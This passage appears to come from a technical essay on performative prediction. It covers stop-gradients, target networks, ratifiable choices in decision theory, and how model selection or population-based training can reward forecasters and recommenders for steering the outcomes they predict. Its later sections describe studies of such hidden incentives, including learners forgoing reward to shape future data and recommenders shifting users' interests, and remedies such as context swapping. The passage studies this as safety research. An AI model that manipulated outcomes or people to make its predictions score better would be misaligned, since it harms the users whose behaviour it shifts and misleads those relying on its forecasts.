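Deep Q-learning, the method behind the DQN system that learned to play Atari games, uses a neural network to estimate a value for each possible action. To keep its targets from moving at every step, DQN calculates them with a *target network*, an older copy of the parameters. The current network trains against these fixed targets for a while, then the program copies its parameters into the target network and repeats the process. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as turning a coupled fixed-point problem into a sequence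 of supervised learning problems.

That sequence is repeated retraining, with copying the network taking the place of deployment. The old network determines the targets, and the new network fits them and then determines the next ones. The procedure is ordinary TD learning if the program copies after every gradient step, and each round is a full retraining if it waits until the fit is complete. In the A-split, starting from estimates of zero, full retraining gives B its correct value in the first round and A its correct value in the second.

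Retraining fully on each set of targets can converge even when taking small steps does not. Baird constructed an example with seven states, eight parameters and no rewards. The policy being evaluated always moves to the seventh state, but the training data include all seven states equally often. With γ = 0.99, TD(0) diverges for any positive step size. But the parameters are flexible enough to fit every target exactly. After a complete fit, every estimate is 0.99 times the seventh state's old estimate, so the estimates shrink toward the correct value of zero by 1% per round.

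For a single forecast, small steps worked whenever full retraining did. Baird's example shows that when estimates share parameters and the target for one depends on another, small steps can fail even though full retraining works.

Waiting longer between copies doesn't always help. In the two-state example with γ = 0.9, a complete fit multiplies w by 1.8, so w diverges faster than before. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) argues more generally that target networks stabilize training but don't change the solution it is heading toward, and that full retraining can fail on off-policy data. The *Survey* reports a more optimistic 2023 result by Fellows and colleagues, that sufficiently infrequent copying makes the updates stable even with off-policy data and nonlinear models. This result must depend on conditions under which full retraining converges, since full retraining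 diverges in the two-state example.

Recent theory covers the cases between the two extremes. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) analyzes what happens as the number of steps between copies varies from ordinary Q-learning to full retraining, and gives conditions under which linear Q-learning with target updates converges exactly at a constant step size. An earlier analysis allowed nonlinear models and any copying schedule, but covered only a deterministic version of TD. *A Contraction Framework for Stochastic Operators with Bootstrapping* (2026) therefore addresses random samples.

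Temporal-difference methods have worked in practice well beyond what these theorems cover. *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that DQN reached human-level control on Atari games without a convergence guarantee, while residual-gradient methods are guaranteed to converge under mild conditions, though only to a local minimum. Overmars and colleagues describe residual algorithms as slow to converge. A guarantee of reaching the minimum is also less useful when the minimum is the wrong answer, as it is in the A-split.

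### Collapse in self-supervised learning

A full gradient also makes the target too easy to predict in some image models. BYOL and SimSiam are methods for learning useful descriptions of images without labels. Both make two altered versions of each photograph, for instance by cropping it differently or changing its colors. A network turns each version into a list of numbers, called its *representation*, and a small additional network, the predictor, predicts one representation from the other. Because both versions show the same photograph, a good representation should capture what they share.

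The task can be solved trivially by giving every image the same representation, which makes prediction perfect but leaves no information in the representation. Both methods put a stop-gradient on the target representation. Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021) report in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs* that removing either the stop-gradient or the predictor makes the representations collapse. For a linear version of SimSiam, they prove that training without the stop-gradient drives all the network's weights to zero, provided the pull toward zero doesn't fade away.

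A model with one weight shows the mechanism. Let an image be a random number with variance 1, and let each altered version add independent noise with variance 0.25. The network multiplies its input by w, and the predictor multiplies the result by q. For half the squared prediction error, the slope with respect to w is

- w((1 − q)² + 0.25(1 + q²)) with the full gradient
- wq(1.25q − 1) with a stop-gradient on the target

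The bracketed term in the full gradient is positive for every q, so training shrinks w to zero. With the stop-gradient and q = 0.5, the slope is −0.1875w, so w grows instead. If the predictor learns too, q approaches 0.8, where the slope is zero and w settles at a useful nonzero value. Without a predictor, q is fixed at 1 and the slope is 0.25w, so the representation collapses despite the stop-gradient.

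The stop-gradient doesn't remove the trivial solution either. At w = 0, both slopes are zero, and training that starts there stays there. Whether a real system avoids collapse depends on details such as the predictor's form. In one of Tian and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, SimSiam with a linear predictor classified 68.1% of images correctly. When they forced the predictor's weight matrix to be symmetric, accuracy fell to 0.1%, no better than guessing, although the stop-gradient was still in place.

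Collapse occurs because the loss rewards it, so a developer can also prevent it by changing the loss. *Bridging the Gap from Asymmetry Tricks to Decorrelation Principles* (Liu, Suganuma and Okatani, 2022) argues that the stop-gradient and predictor together implicitly push different features of the representation to be uncorrelated. Replacing the stop-gradient with an explicit penalty for correlated features gave comparable results on ImageNet.

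### How far the parallel reaches

In all these cases, the full gradient gives credit for making the target easier to predict, and the stop-gradient removes that credit. The parallel supports this part of the case for training forecasters with a stop-gradient, as does experience with large networks, where the method often works without a proof. But in pure value prediction, the learner's estimates change only its target, not the actual rewards. State B gives a reward of 1 whether its estimate is 1 or 3/4, so visiting B reveals the error in the lower estimate. A newspaper's forecast of a bank run, by contrast, affects the run itself.

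TD learning with a table of values also has only one self-consistent answer, or fixed point, when γ is below 1, because full retraining multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Nothing comparable limits how strongly depositors respond to a newspaper's forecast, so forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 could each be accurate if published. The success of TD learning at finding the true values is therefore no evidence that a forecaster will reach a harmless fixed point.

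The warnings about divergence transfer better, because they depend on the form of the update. Suppose the newspaper's predictor has one parameter, p, and gives the probability of a run as p for a small bank and 2p for a large one. The small bank's depositors watch only the large bank's forecast, and they run with probability 0.9 × 2p. If the newspaper retrains on the small bank's outcomes alone, p rises from 0.1 to 0.18 and then 0.324, until the large bank's forecast reaches 1. If it also trains on the large bank's outcomes, and runs there happen 5% of the time whatever the newspaper publishes, retraining converges. When the forecast for one event can affect another event, a developer would need to check which outcomes are missing from the training data.

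The comparison with forecasts becomes closer in *control*, where a learner uses its value estimates to choose actions, so the estimates change its behavior and therefore its data. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) discusses how such a learner can cycle between policies forever.

A learner with one parameter and two actions can do this. It estimates the reward for going left as w and for going right as 2w, and always takes the action with the higher estimate. The true reward is 1 for left and −2 for right. After going left, the learner fits w = 1, which makes its estimate for right 2, so it goes right next. It then fits w = −1, which makes its estimates −1 for left and −2 for right, so it goes left again. The learner alternates forever, though each new estimate is correct for the action just taken. No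 value of w is accurate for the behavior it produces, just as no forecast is correct under the officials' rule with the sharp threshold.

Control also shows that a stop-gradient alone doesn't make the finished system indifferent to its influence on outcomes. DQN holds its targets fixed during each update, but it still learns which actions lead to high scores and picks them. The newspaper's system would do much the same if it chose between forecasts by comparing their average losses. A forecaster that only reports its predictions doesn't choose between them by their consequences, and its indifference depends on this as well as on the stop-gradient.

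## Self-consistent forecasts as ratifiable choices

A forecast is performatively stable if, given how the public responds to it, no other forecast would do better. Similarly, decision theorists call a choice *ratifiable* if no other option looks better once the agent is confident that she will make that choice. Ratifiability matters when an agent's choice is evidence about her situation, and the two main theories of rational choice disagree about such cases.

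*Evidential decision theory* ranks each option by how well the agent would expect things to go if she learned that she had chosen it. The usual test is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. If he is right 99% of the time, an evidential agent expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, so she takes only the opaque box.

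*Causal decision theory* ranks options by what choosing them would cause, holding fixed everything the choice can't affect. The predictor has already acted, so the contents of the opaque box are settled. Whatever they are, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, so a causal agent takes both. She expects the opaque box to be empty, but doesn't think taking only that box would have filled it.

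A causal agent treats the contents as constant even though they vary with her choice, much as a stop-gradient treats the outcome as constant even though it varies with the forecast.

### Choices that undermine themselves

Causal reasoning becomes unstable when the agent's growing confidence in an option makes another option look better. The classic case is Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1976. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) uses a version in which a man learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. The man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death is good at predicting what the man will do and has already decided which city to visit. Surviving is worth 10 and dying is worth 0. If the man becomes confident that he will stay, he expects Death in Damascus, so Aleppo looks better, but if he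 becomes confident that he will flee, he expects Death in Aleppo, so Damascus looks better.

In 1983, Richard Jeffrey proposed a test for such cases. The agent imagines that she has made her final decision but hasn't yet carried it out, and she ranks all the options again using the beliefs she would then have. Her decision is ratifiable if the option she chose still ranks at least as high as any other. Neither city passes this test. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes passes, because an agent who was sure of taking one box would expect it to be full and would want the extra $1,000 too.

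In 1990, Brian Skyrms turned the test into a process called *deliberational dynamics*. The agent starts with some credence (degree of belief) that she will choose each option. She works out which option looks best given those credences, becomes somewhat more confident that she will choose it, and repeats the calculation with her new credences. She stops when no option looks better than the mixture she has reached.

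Bell and colleagues also describe an asymmetric version of Death in Damascus, in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. If the man has credence a that he will go to Aleppo, and expects Death there with the same probability, then going is worth 10 − 5a and staying is worth 10a. Suppose he raises a by four percentage points for every unit by which Aleppo looks better, and lowers it at the same rate when Damascus looks better. From 0.5, his credence moves to 0.6, 0.64 and 0.656, and it approaches 2/3, where both cities are worth 6.67. If he instead became certain of going to whichever city looked better, he would switch between the two forever, as the traffic service did under full retraining.

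Philosophers disagree about what the agent should do at the end of this process. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, argues that a rational person should never be able to foresee that she will regret her decision. His theory treats the final credences as a mixed decision, such as going to Aleppo with probability 2/3, and under certain conditions standard game theory follows from it. Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, argues that an act can be rational even if the agent will regret it. He was answering Andy Egan, who described cases where causal decision theory seems to recommend acts that the agent is sure to regret. In one case, a man can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He is fairly sure he isn't a psychopath, but he believes that only a psychopath would press it. Joyce replies that Egan has the agent commit herself too early, before she has used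 everything her own leanings reveal about the consequences of her acts. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that in many of these cases the defence based on mixed decisions calculates expected utility incorrectly, and he tentatively sides with Joyce.

The dispute over mixed decisions matters less for forecasts, because a forecaster can publish 0.5 as a single definite forecast, while the man has to go to one city or the other. On the road where drivers do the opposite of what the traffic service announces, forecasting either a certain jam or a certainly clear road undermines itself, as choosing either city does, but a forecast of 0.5 is ratifiable.

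### The oracle game

Treutlein and Hudson describe self-consistent forecasts as the equilibria of a two-player game. The first player picks a forecast p, and her payoff is its expected score if the event has probability q. The second player picks the belief q, and his payoff is −(q − f(p))², so he does best by setting q equal to f(p), the event's actual probability given the forecast. Treutlein and Hudson suggest thinking of the players as two parts of one oracle, one that makes forecasts and one that updates its beliefs.

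A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only their own. The belief player's best choice is q = f(p) and, under a strictly proper score, the forecaster's is p = q. Both conditions can hold exactly when p = f(p), so the equilibria of the game are the fixed points of f. Replacing the squared error in the belief player's payoff with any other payoff that is highest at q = f(p) leaves the equilibria unchanged.

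The bank has three such equilibria, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. A forecast of 1 has the lowest loss but isn't an equilibrium. If the forecaster plays 1, the belief player sets q to 0.946. With q held there, the forecaster can lower her expected loss from 0.054 to 0.051 by switching to 0.946. The belief player then lowers q to 0.926, the forecaster follows, and the two move down towards 0.9. Treutlein and Hudson point out that these alternating best replies amount to full retraining. If the forecaster instead takes small steps in the direction that improves her score while the belief player keeps q equal to f(p), the result is training with a stop-gradient.

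The equilibrium changes if the players move in order. Suppose the forecaster commits to p first, and the belief player picks q after seeing it. The forecaster can work out that he will reply with f(p), so she chooses the p that scores best against f(p). In the bank example, she announces 1. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, and Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues used it in 2020 to describe performatively optimal models. The payoffs are the same as before, and the optimum returns only because the forecaster now treats q as a reply to her forecast instead of as a given.

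Allowing random forecasts does not create an equilibrium when f jumps. The belief player's best answer to a random forecast is the average of f(p), which is a single number, and the forecaster's only best reply is to report that number rather than randomize. The oracle game therefore has no equilibrium under the officials' rule with the sharp threshold.

### Why a causal forecaster ratifies only fixed points

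The argument that a forecaster could reason her way to a self-consistent forecast rests on five premises:

1. She wants the lowest expected loss under a strictly proper score, and she can report any probability.
2. She compares reports causally, so she holds fixed whatever her report doesn't cause.
3. She believes that her report doesn't cause the event or affect its probability.
4. She knows that her report is still evidence about the event. If she learned that she was going to report p, she would give the event a probability of f(p).
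5. She settles only on a report that is ratifiable.

Suppose she is confident that she will report p. By premise 4, she gives the event a probability of f(p). By premises 2 and 3, she holds that probability fixed while she considers other reports. By premise 1, the best of them is f(p). Under the quadratic rule, her planned report has an expected loss that is higher than this best report's by exactly

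(p − f(p))²

By premise 5, this difference must be zero, so she can settle only where p = f(p).

Without premise 5, she might publish her first guess. If she initially gave a run a probability of 0.3, she would report 0.3, although the actual probability would then be 0.246. Without premise 4, she would have one fixed belief about the bank and would report it no matter how wrong her own report showed it to be.

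An evidential forecaster rejects premise 2. She judges each report p using f(p), the probability she would give the event on learning that she had reported p. Her expected loss for p is therefore L(p), which takes the forecast's influence into account, so she chooses the performatively optimal forecast, which is 1 for the bank.

Her choice to publish 1 isn't ratifiable. Once she is sure she will publish 1, she gives a run a probability of 0.946 and can see that 0.946 would be a better report of that belief. Arntzenius argues that evidential decision theory leads to this kind of foreseeable regret. The forecaster can reply, as an agent who takes one box in Newcomb's problem can, that those who act on the regret do worse. Forecasters who publish 0.946 face a run with probability 0.926, and their expected loss is 0.069, compared with 0.054 for publishing 1.

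### Whether a public forecast is a Newcomb problem

For the newspaper, premise 3 is false. Newcomb's predictor has filled the box before the agent chooses, but the depositors withdraw their money because they have read the forecast. A causal reasoner who knows this doesn't hold the probability of a run fixed. She works out what each forecast would cause, and she reaches the same answer as the evidential forecaster:

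| How the forecaster compares reports | What she believes about the link between forecast and run | What she can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Causally | The two are correlated, but the forecast has no effect | 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 |
| Causally | The forecast causes depositors to act | 1 |
| Evidentially | Either of these | 1 |

Treutlein and Hudson say that their causal agent is restricted to fixed points only if it believes the link between its forecast and the event's probability is *acausal*, meaning that the two are correlated but the forecast does not affect the probability.

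Some forecasts fit this description. Suppose a few large depositors run their own copy of the newspaper's model the evening before and act on its output. The next morning's forecast reaches readers too late to affect anything, but it is excellent evidence of what the large depositors have already done. A causal forecaster would ratify only 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, while an evidential one would publish 1 because doing so would be good news about how predictable the outcome was.

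A causal reasoner with accurate beliefs about her readers will ordinarily use her forecasts to steer outcomes, so a developer can't argue that a predictor is safe because it reasons causally. Stop-gradient training reaches the fixed points differently, by omitting the influence term from the update whether or not the influence is real. This doesn't require anyone to hold a false belief about the influence.

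### Beliefs that affect their own truth

Forecasters can decline to publish, but some philosophers have asked what a person should believe when the belief alone affects the facts. *Epistemic decision theory* treats a credence as something an agent adopts for accuracy, as measured by a proper score. In one case that Hilary Greaves examined in 2013, a man is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed. Here f(x) = x, so every credence is self-consistent. A man who wanted the best expected score would choose a credence of 1 or 0, since either would make the outcome certain. The score would give him no reason to prefer 1, the credence with which he survives.

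In Greaves's hardest case, the most accurate credences differ from the ones the evidence supports. Emily is walking through a garden and plainly sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If x is her credence that there is a child in front of her, each of the ten will come out to play with probability 1 − x/2. Emily must adopt credences about all eleven children.

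If she believes what she sees, x is 1, each of the ten comes out with probability 0.5, and her best credence for each of them is 0.5. Her total expected quadratic loss is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she convinces herself that there is no child in front of her, x is 0 and all ten children are certain to come out. She can then be certain, and right, about each of them. Her total loss is 1, all of it from denying the child she can see. With honest credences about the ten, her total loss is

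1 + 3x − 1.5x²

which rises all the way from x = 0 to x = 1, so any weakening of her belief in the visible child pays.

Greaves found that a variant of causal epistemic decision theory handles most of her examples well, but that no version gives the intuitively right answer in cases like Emily's. Emily's belief causes the children to come out, so causal reasoning gives her no reason to resist. According to Treutlein and Hudson, a deliberational causal agent of the kind Greaves discusses would end at an equilibrium of the oracle game, while an evidential agent would choose the performative optimum.

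Jason Konek and Ben Levinstein replied to Greaves by separating the value of being in a state of belief from the value of the act of adopting it. An act is good if it changes the world for the better, but a belief is supposed to fit the world, so they judge credences against the facts as they stand and give a belief no credit for making those facts easier to match. Joyce also resists treating credences as acts chosen for their results. He thinks expected accuracy should test whether the evidence supports a set of beliefs, and that a credence should still look best when the fact that one holds it is included in the evidence.

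Konek and Levinstein's comparison is close to what a stop-gradient does. On Emily's eleven questions, a predictor trained with a stop-gradient would settle on 1 for the visible child and 0.5 for each of the others. With the full gradient, it would learn to assign 0 to the visible child. The philosophical replies give a reason to call the first set of beliefs rational despite its higher loss. But they are about how to evaluate beliefs, and they don't prevent a system that selects its outputs as acts from steering outcomes.

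Oesterheld and colleagues note that Greaves's examples of agents knowingly adopting false beliefs involve several propositions at once. The newspaper misreports even when it makes only a single yes-or-no forecast.

### Reinforcement learners and ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues show that some common learning programs tend toward ratifiable choices even without a built-in decision theory. They study environments in which rewards depend on both the action the learner takes and its *policy*, the probabilities with which it picks each action. In their example, a company tests careful and aggressive driving in self-driving cars on randomly chosen days. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using that day, and careful driving does better. Once careful cars are common, drivers learn that they can cut in front of them, and some of the benefit disappears.

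These learners are value-based, meaning that they estimate each action's average reward from experience and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. Suppose such a learner's policy settles, its estimates become accurate for that policy, and it eventually takes only actions with the highest estimates. Then every action it still takes must be at least as good as every alternative, given that policy, so the policy is ratifiable. Otherwise, a better action would have a higher estimate, and the learner would move towards it.

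In this version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability w, the same probability with which the learner takes only that box. The opaque box is worth 10 when full, and the transparent box is worth 5. Taking one box therefore earns 10w on average, and taking both earns 5 + 10w. Because taking both is better by 5 at every w, the learner can settle only on taking both, which earns 5. The policy's overall average reward is 5 + 5w, so always taking one box would have earned 10. This result assumes that the learner never stops trying each action. A learner that stopped exploring early could keep taking one box because it had never found out what taking both would earn.

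In the earlier example, a system that learns the average loss of each possible forecast ends up at the performative optimum because depositors read each forecast before they act. Suppose instead that they act before each forecast appears, based on what the system usually publishes. If it usually publishes 1, a run has a probability of 0.946, even on the few occasions when the system tries 0.9. The average loss is then 0.0540 for a forecast of 1 and 0.0532 for 0.9, so the system moves away from 1. If it usually publishes 0.9, the average loss is 0.1 for a forecast of 1 and 0.09 for 0.9, so it does not return to 1. Value-based learning therefore rewards influence that works through each separate forecast, but not influence that works through the system's reputation.

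Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions depend continuously on the policy. Their proof uses a fixed-point theorem, like the proof that a continuous f has a self-consistent forecast. Without continuity, a ratifiable policy may not exist. Again, a learner may not reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists. In the symmetric version of Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An *ε-greedy* learner picks the action with the highest estimate except in occasional random trials, so it can't hold that policy and never settles. Even if it spends half its days in each city, it meets Death nearly every day, because its policy on any given day strongly favors one city and Death knows the policy.

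A *softmax* learner can do better. It gives every action some probability, with more for actions that have higher estimates, and it favors those actions more strongly as a setting called the temperature falls. In simulations of the asymmetric version, Bell and colleagues found that softmax learners reliably reached the ratifiable policy, which is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, when the temperature fell slowly enough.

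Even with slow cooling, a learner may not converge. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action problem in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each action a third of the time, but a learner near that policy moves away from it on average. They prove that a softmax learner almost surely never converges to any policy in this problem. Training moves away from the bank's middle forecast in a similar way.

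Their other example is rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays with the same probabilities as the learner, where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Always playing rock would draw every game. But when the learner always plays rock, so does the opponent, and paper would win. Once the learner switches to paper, scissors would win, and so on. Playing each a third of the time is ratifiable and earns −3 per game on average. Bell and colleagues conjecture that softmax learners never settle in this game, and the runs they plotted support this, but they have no proof.

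All this is a defect for designers who want high reward. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites it as a reason to evaluate policies more directly instead of learning only the values of actions. Bell and colleagues mention a similar remedy, a program that learns to predict the reward of a whole policy. In forecasting, the same remedy would restore the incentive that a stop-gradient removes, because a system that compared whole policies would find that being known to publish 1 brings a lower loss than being known to publish 0.9.

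### Choosing among several equilibria

Often more than one option is ratifiable. Bell and colleagues give the example of a coordination game in which an agent plays against an opponent who follows the same policy. Each receives 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing a, always choosing b, and choosing a with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable. An agent who deliberates gradually, starting with a credence of 0.3 that it will choose a, will become convinced it will choose b, and so receive 1, while one who starts at 0.4 will settle on a and receive 2.

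Initial credence plays the same role in deliberation as initialization does in training. A forecaster who satisfied the five premises and deliberated about the bank by repeatedly replacing p with f(p) would follow the same path as full retraining, so her first guess would determine whether she ended up at 0.1 or 0.9. She would not reach 0.6, although it is equally ratifiable.

The forecaster deliberates before she publishes anything, so she must already know f, but no depositor is affected until she has finished. Training requires no knowledge of f, and the system learns from bank runs that its intermediate forecasts help to cause. The forecaster's initial credence can also rest on evidence, such as the fact that this bank has always been sound, whereas a network's initial weights are mostly random.

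A forecaster who knows f can also list all the fixed points and compare them, which stop-gradient updates never do. The definition of ratifiability allows this, so an agent could choose the ratifiable option with the best expected result. A forecaster who followed this rule would be the honest score maximizer. She would publish only ratifiable forecasts, but she would cause a panic whenever that was the more predictable outcome.

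## How influence can return to the training signal

A training process can reward influence even if every gradient step holds the outcome fixed. Developers also try different settings and keep the versions of a model that score well, and those scores may depend on outcomes the models influenced.

Influenced outcomes can return to training through the data or through the choice between models. In *data feedback*, they become part of the next dataset. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a lender whose model approves a loan at a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely. The result enters the data for the next model. This is ordinary repeated retraining, which gives the model no credit for causing the default. In *selection feedback*, someone compares models by their losses and keeps the best. If each model influenced the outcomes on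 which it was scored, the losses being compared include the effect of that influence.

Training a model on data it has influenced is easy to confuse with selecting models by their loss. The post *Predictors as Agents* argued that a system trained purely to predict would choose the self-consistent prediction on which it scores best, but its author later retracted the argument. Suppose a model outputs prediction A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and each comes true when the model outputs it. The new data then contain A and B in the same proportions, so training on them favors neither, even if B is easier to predict. But if some copies of the model always output A, others always output B, and a developer keeps B copies at twice the rate of A copies because their losses are lower, B's share rises from 30% to 46% after one round of selection and 63% after two.

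### Ten copies of the bank forecaster

Suppose the newspaper's developer trains ten copies of the forecaster, each in a different town with its own bank and the same response function. The copies start with forecasts of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. Stop-gradient training moves the six that start below 0.6 to a forecast of 0.1, and the other four to 0.9. The developer then keeps the copy with the lowest realized loss.

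Each of the ten copies now has a 10% chance of a loss of 0.81 and otherwise has a loss of 0.01, so they all have an expected loss of 0.09. The winner is therefore a matter of luck, and it publishes 0.1 with probability 60% only because six of the ten copies do. If the developer keeps replacing the worst copies with duplicates of the best, one of the two forecasts eventually takes over by chance, again with a 60% probability that it is 0.1.

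The tie ends when forecasts near 1 enter the pool:

| Published forecast | Actual probability of a run | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.085 | 0.079 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.090 |
| 0.95 | 0.928 | 0.068 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

This can happen if the developer compares the copies before training has finished. At the start, the copy at 0.95 has the lowest expected loss of the ten. A faulty copy that always published 1 would do even better. After about 340 forecasts from each, its advantage over a copy at 0.9 would typically reach two standard errors.

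Selection also restores the influence term when the copies differ only slightly. Suppose their forecasts are spread narrowly around p with variance v, and the developer gives each copy a weight of 1 − s × (its loss − the average loss), where s is small. This changes the average forecast by −s times the covariance between forecast and loss. Over a narrow range the loss is nearly a straight line with slope L′(p), so the change is approximately

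−s × v × L′(p)

Since L′(p) is the full gradient, one round of selection is a step of full-gradient descent with step size sv, even though stop-gradient training produced every copy. Further stop-gradient training moves the forecasts back toward self-consistency, and the result depends on which effect is stronger. If training has made all the copies identical, v is zero and selection has no effect.

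### Settings chosen by accumulated loss

Treutlein and Hudson warn that a search for the learning algorithm with the lowest total loss during training would select algorithms that leave out the stop-gradient.

Even a search over step sizes can defeat the stop-gradient. Suppose the newspaper's system starts at 0.95 and makes 100 forecasts. With a step size of 0.1, training brings the forecast down to 0.9, and the total expected loss is about 8.7. With a step size of zero, the forecast stays at 0.95, and the total is about 6.8. A search for the lowest total loss would therefore choose zero, which turns training off, and the newspaper would go on overstating the risk.

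*Population-based training* gives selection more control, because it copies the models as well as their hyperparameters. It trains many learners in parallel. After a fixed number of steps, called the *interval*, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%, then makes small random changes to the hyperparameters.

### Two tests for hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether such an outer loop can change what a learner does without changing its loss function. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own data. An incentive to cause such a change is *hidden* if the learner behaves as if the incentive didn't exist, and *revealed* if the learner would learn to act on it, given enough capacity and experience.

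Their first test is a prediction problem with no inputs. In each round, the learner predicts two random numbers, both with mean zero. The second always has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of σ² unless the learner predicted more than 0.5 for the second number in the previous round, in which case its variance is zero. Under squared error, the best prediction for the current round is zero for both. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to the current loss but reduces the next round's loss by σ², so it lowers the total loss over time if σ² is above 0.25. A learner fails the test if it does this.

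In the second test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting raises the current reward by 1/2 and lowers the next round's reward by 1. The learner uses a policy-gradient method that counts only the current reward, so it should learn to defect. The learner fails if it mostly cooperates, because that means giving up reward now for a better situation later.

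The learners almost never failed either test without an outer loop, but they often failed both under population-based training with a large population. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and found that larger populations and shorter intervals produced more failures.

Population-based training scored each learner only on the last round of the interval, and learners failed even when the interval was one round long. So the outer loop judging learners over more than one round does not seem to fully explain the failures. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also exploits a correlation, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too and so earns more. Suppose five learners all cooperate and earn 0, until one starts to defect. It earns 1/2, and selection copies it over another learner. By the third round, both defectors are playing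 against their own earlier defections and earn −1/2, so selection starts to replace them with cooperators.

Krueger and colleagues ran a control experiment for each explanation. To isolate the longer period, they used a policy-gradient outer loop that maximized total reward over the interval. This loop produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one round. To isolate the correlation, they used Q-learning with no outer loop and no weight on future rewards, and 10 of 30 learners came to cooperate most of the time. This happened only when the learner was given a made-up memory of defecting twice and the first round was treated as if it followed cooperation. From other starting points, the learners always came to defect.

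The cooperating Q-learners never settle on a policy, so they don't contradict Bell and colleagues' result that value-based learners can settle only on ratifiable policies. When such a learner is mostly cooperating, an occasional random defection earns 1/2 and makes defecting look better. It then defects repeatedly, earning −1/2 each time, until cooperating looks better again. Its estimated values for cooperating and defecting stayed close together, at about −0.07.

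### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which article each user would click, and the site used these predictions to choose an article to display. Users became more interested in the topics they saw, and they visited more often if they liked what the site showed them. The network could therefore become more accurate by learning users' tastes, by making those tastes more predictable, or by attracting users who were easy to predict.

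The experiment compared ordinary training with population-based training that selected for accuracy every ten steps. Each of the 20 trials used 20 networks on separate copies of the site. With selection, accuracy rose faster, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall.

A more accurate network shows users more of what they already like, so accuracy alone could explain some of the extra change. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared networks with the same accuracy. Selection was associated with larger shifts in both the mix of users and their interests above 60% accuracy, but with smaller shifts at low accuracy. This pattern held as long as the user types were about equally common at the start and the mix of users changed faster than their interests. The simulation assumes that recommendations change people, so it shows that selection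 can amplify such changes but doesn't measure how large they are on real sites.

### Removing influence from the selection score

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*. Each learner moves to a different copy of the environment after every step, so another learner benefits from anything it does to improve future rewards. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behavior nearly to the level seen without an outer loop, although in the prisoner's dilemma a population of ten with an interval of one still cooperated up to 20% of the time. All 30 Q-learners passed with swapping. On the news site, however, swapping didn't noticeably reduce the shifts. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it isn't appropriate there, because the copies of the site drift apart and the best recommendations may then differ between them.

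Context swapping wouldn't help the newspaper either, because it works only against influence whose benefit arrives after the swap. A forecast of 1 makes a run more likely in the same town on the same day, before the copy moves on. A copy that published 1 everywhere would still have an expected loss of 0.054.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), Farquhar, Carey and Everitt reran the news-site simulation with 100 random seeds. Context swapping slowed the drift in users' interests at first but eventually led to more drift. It also made the networks more accurate, and in this simulation an accurate network shows users the same topics more often. Farquhar and colleagues point out that each learner eventually returns to the same environment, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it.

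They changed the selection score instead. One version scored each network as if users still had their original interests, and another as if users had seen random recommendations. These scores reduced the drift without meaningfully harming accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. Removing the incentive to change users' interests did not eliminate the drift. The simulated users always grow more interested in what they see, so even completely random recommendations caused some.

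This remedy amounts to a stop-gradient on the selection step. The newspaper's developer could score every copy against the probability of a run if some default forecast were published. With a default of 0.1, a copy at 0.1 has an expected loss of 0.09 and a copy at 0.9 has one of 0.73. A default of 0.9 reverses the two losses. Either way, a forecast of 1 no longer wins by making runs more predictable, but the developer's choice of default now determines which fixed point survives. The developer would also need to know what would have happened after a forecast that nobody published. Farquhar and colleagues could calculate this because they controlled the simulation, and they warn that experiments generally can't reveal such effects over more than one step.

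### Choosing a version by its live record

When a company tests two versions of a product and keeps the more accurate one, that is also selection. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) note in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that anyone who chooses which recommender to deploy is implicitly choosing its effects on users. The same applies when a developer picks a *checkpoint*, a version of the model saved partway through training, by its performance in live use.

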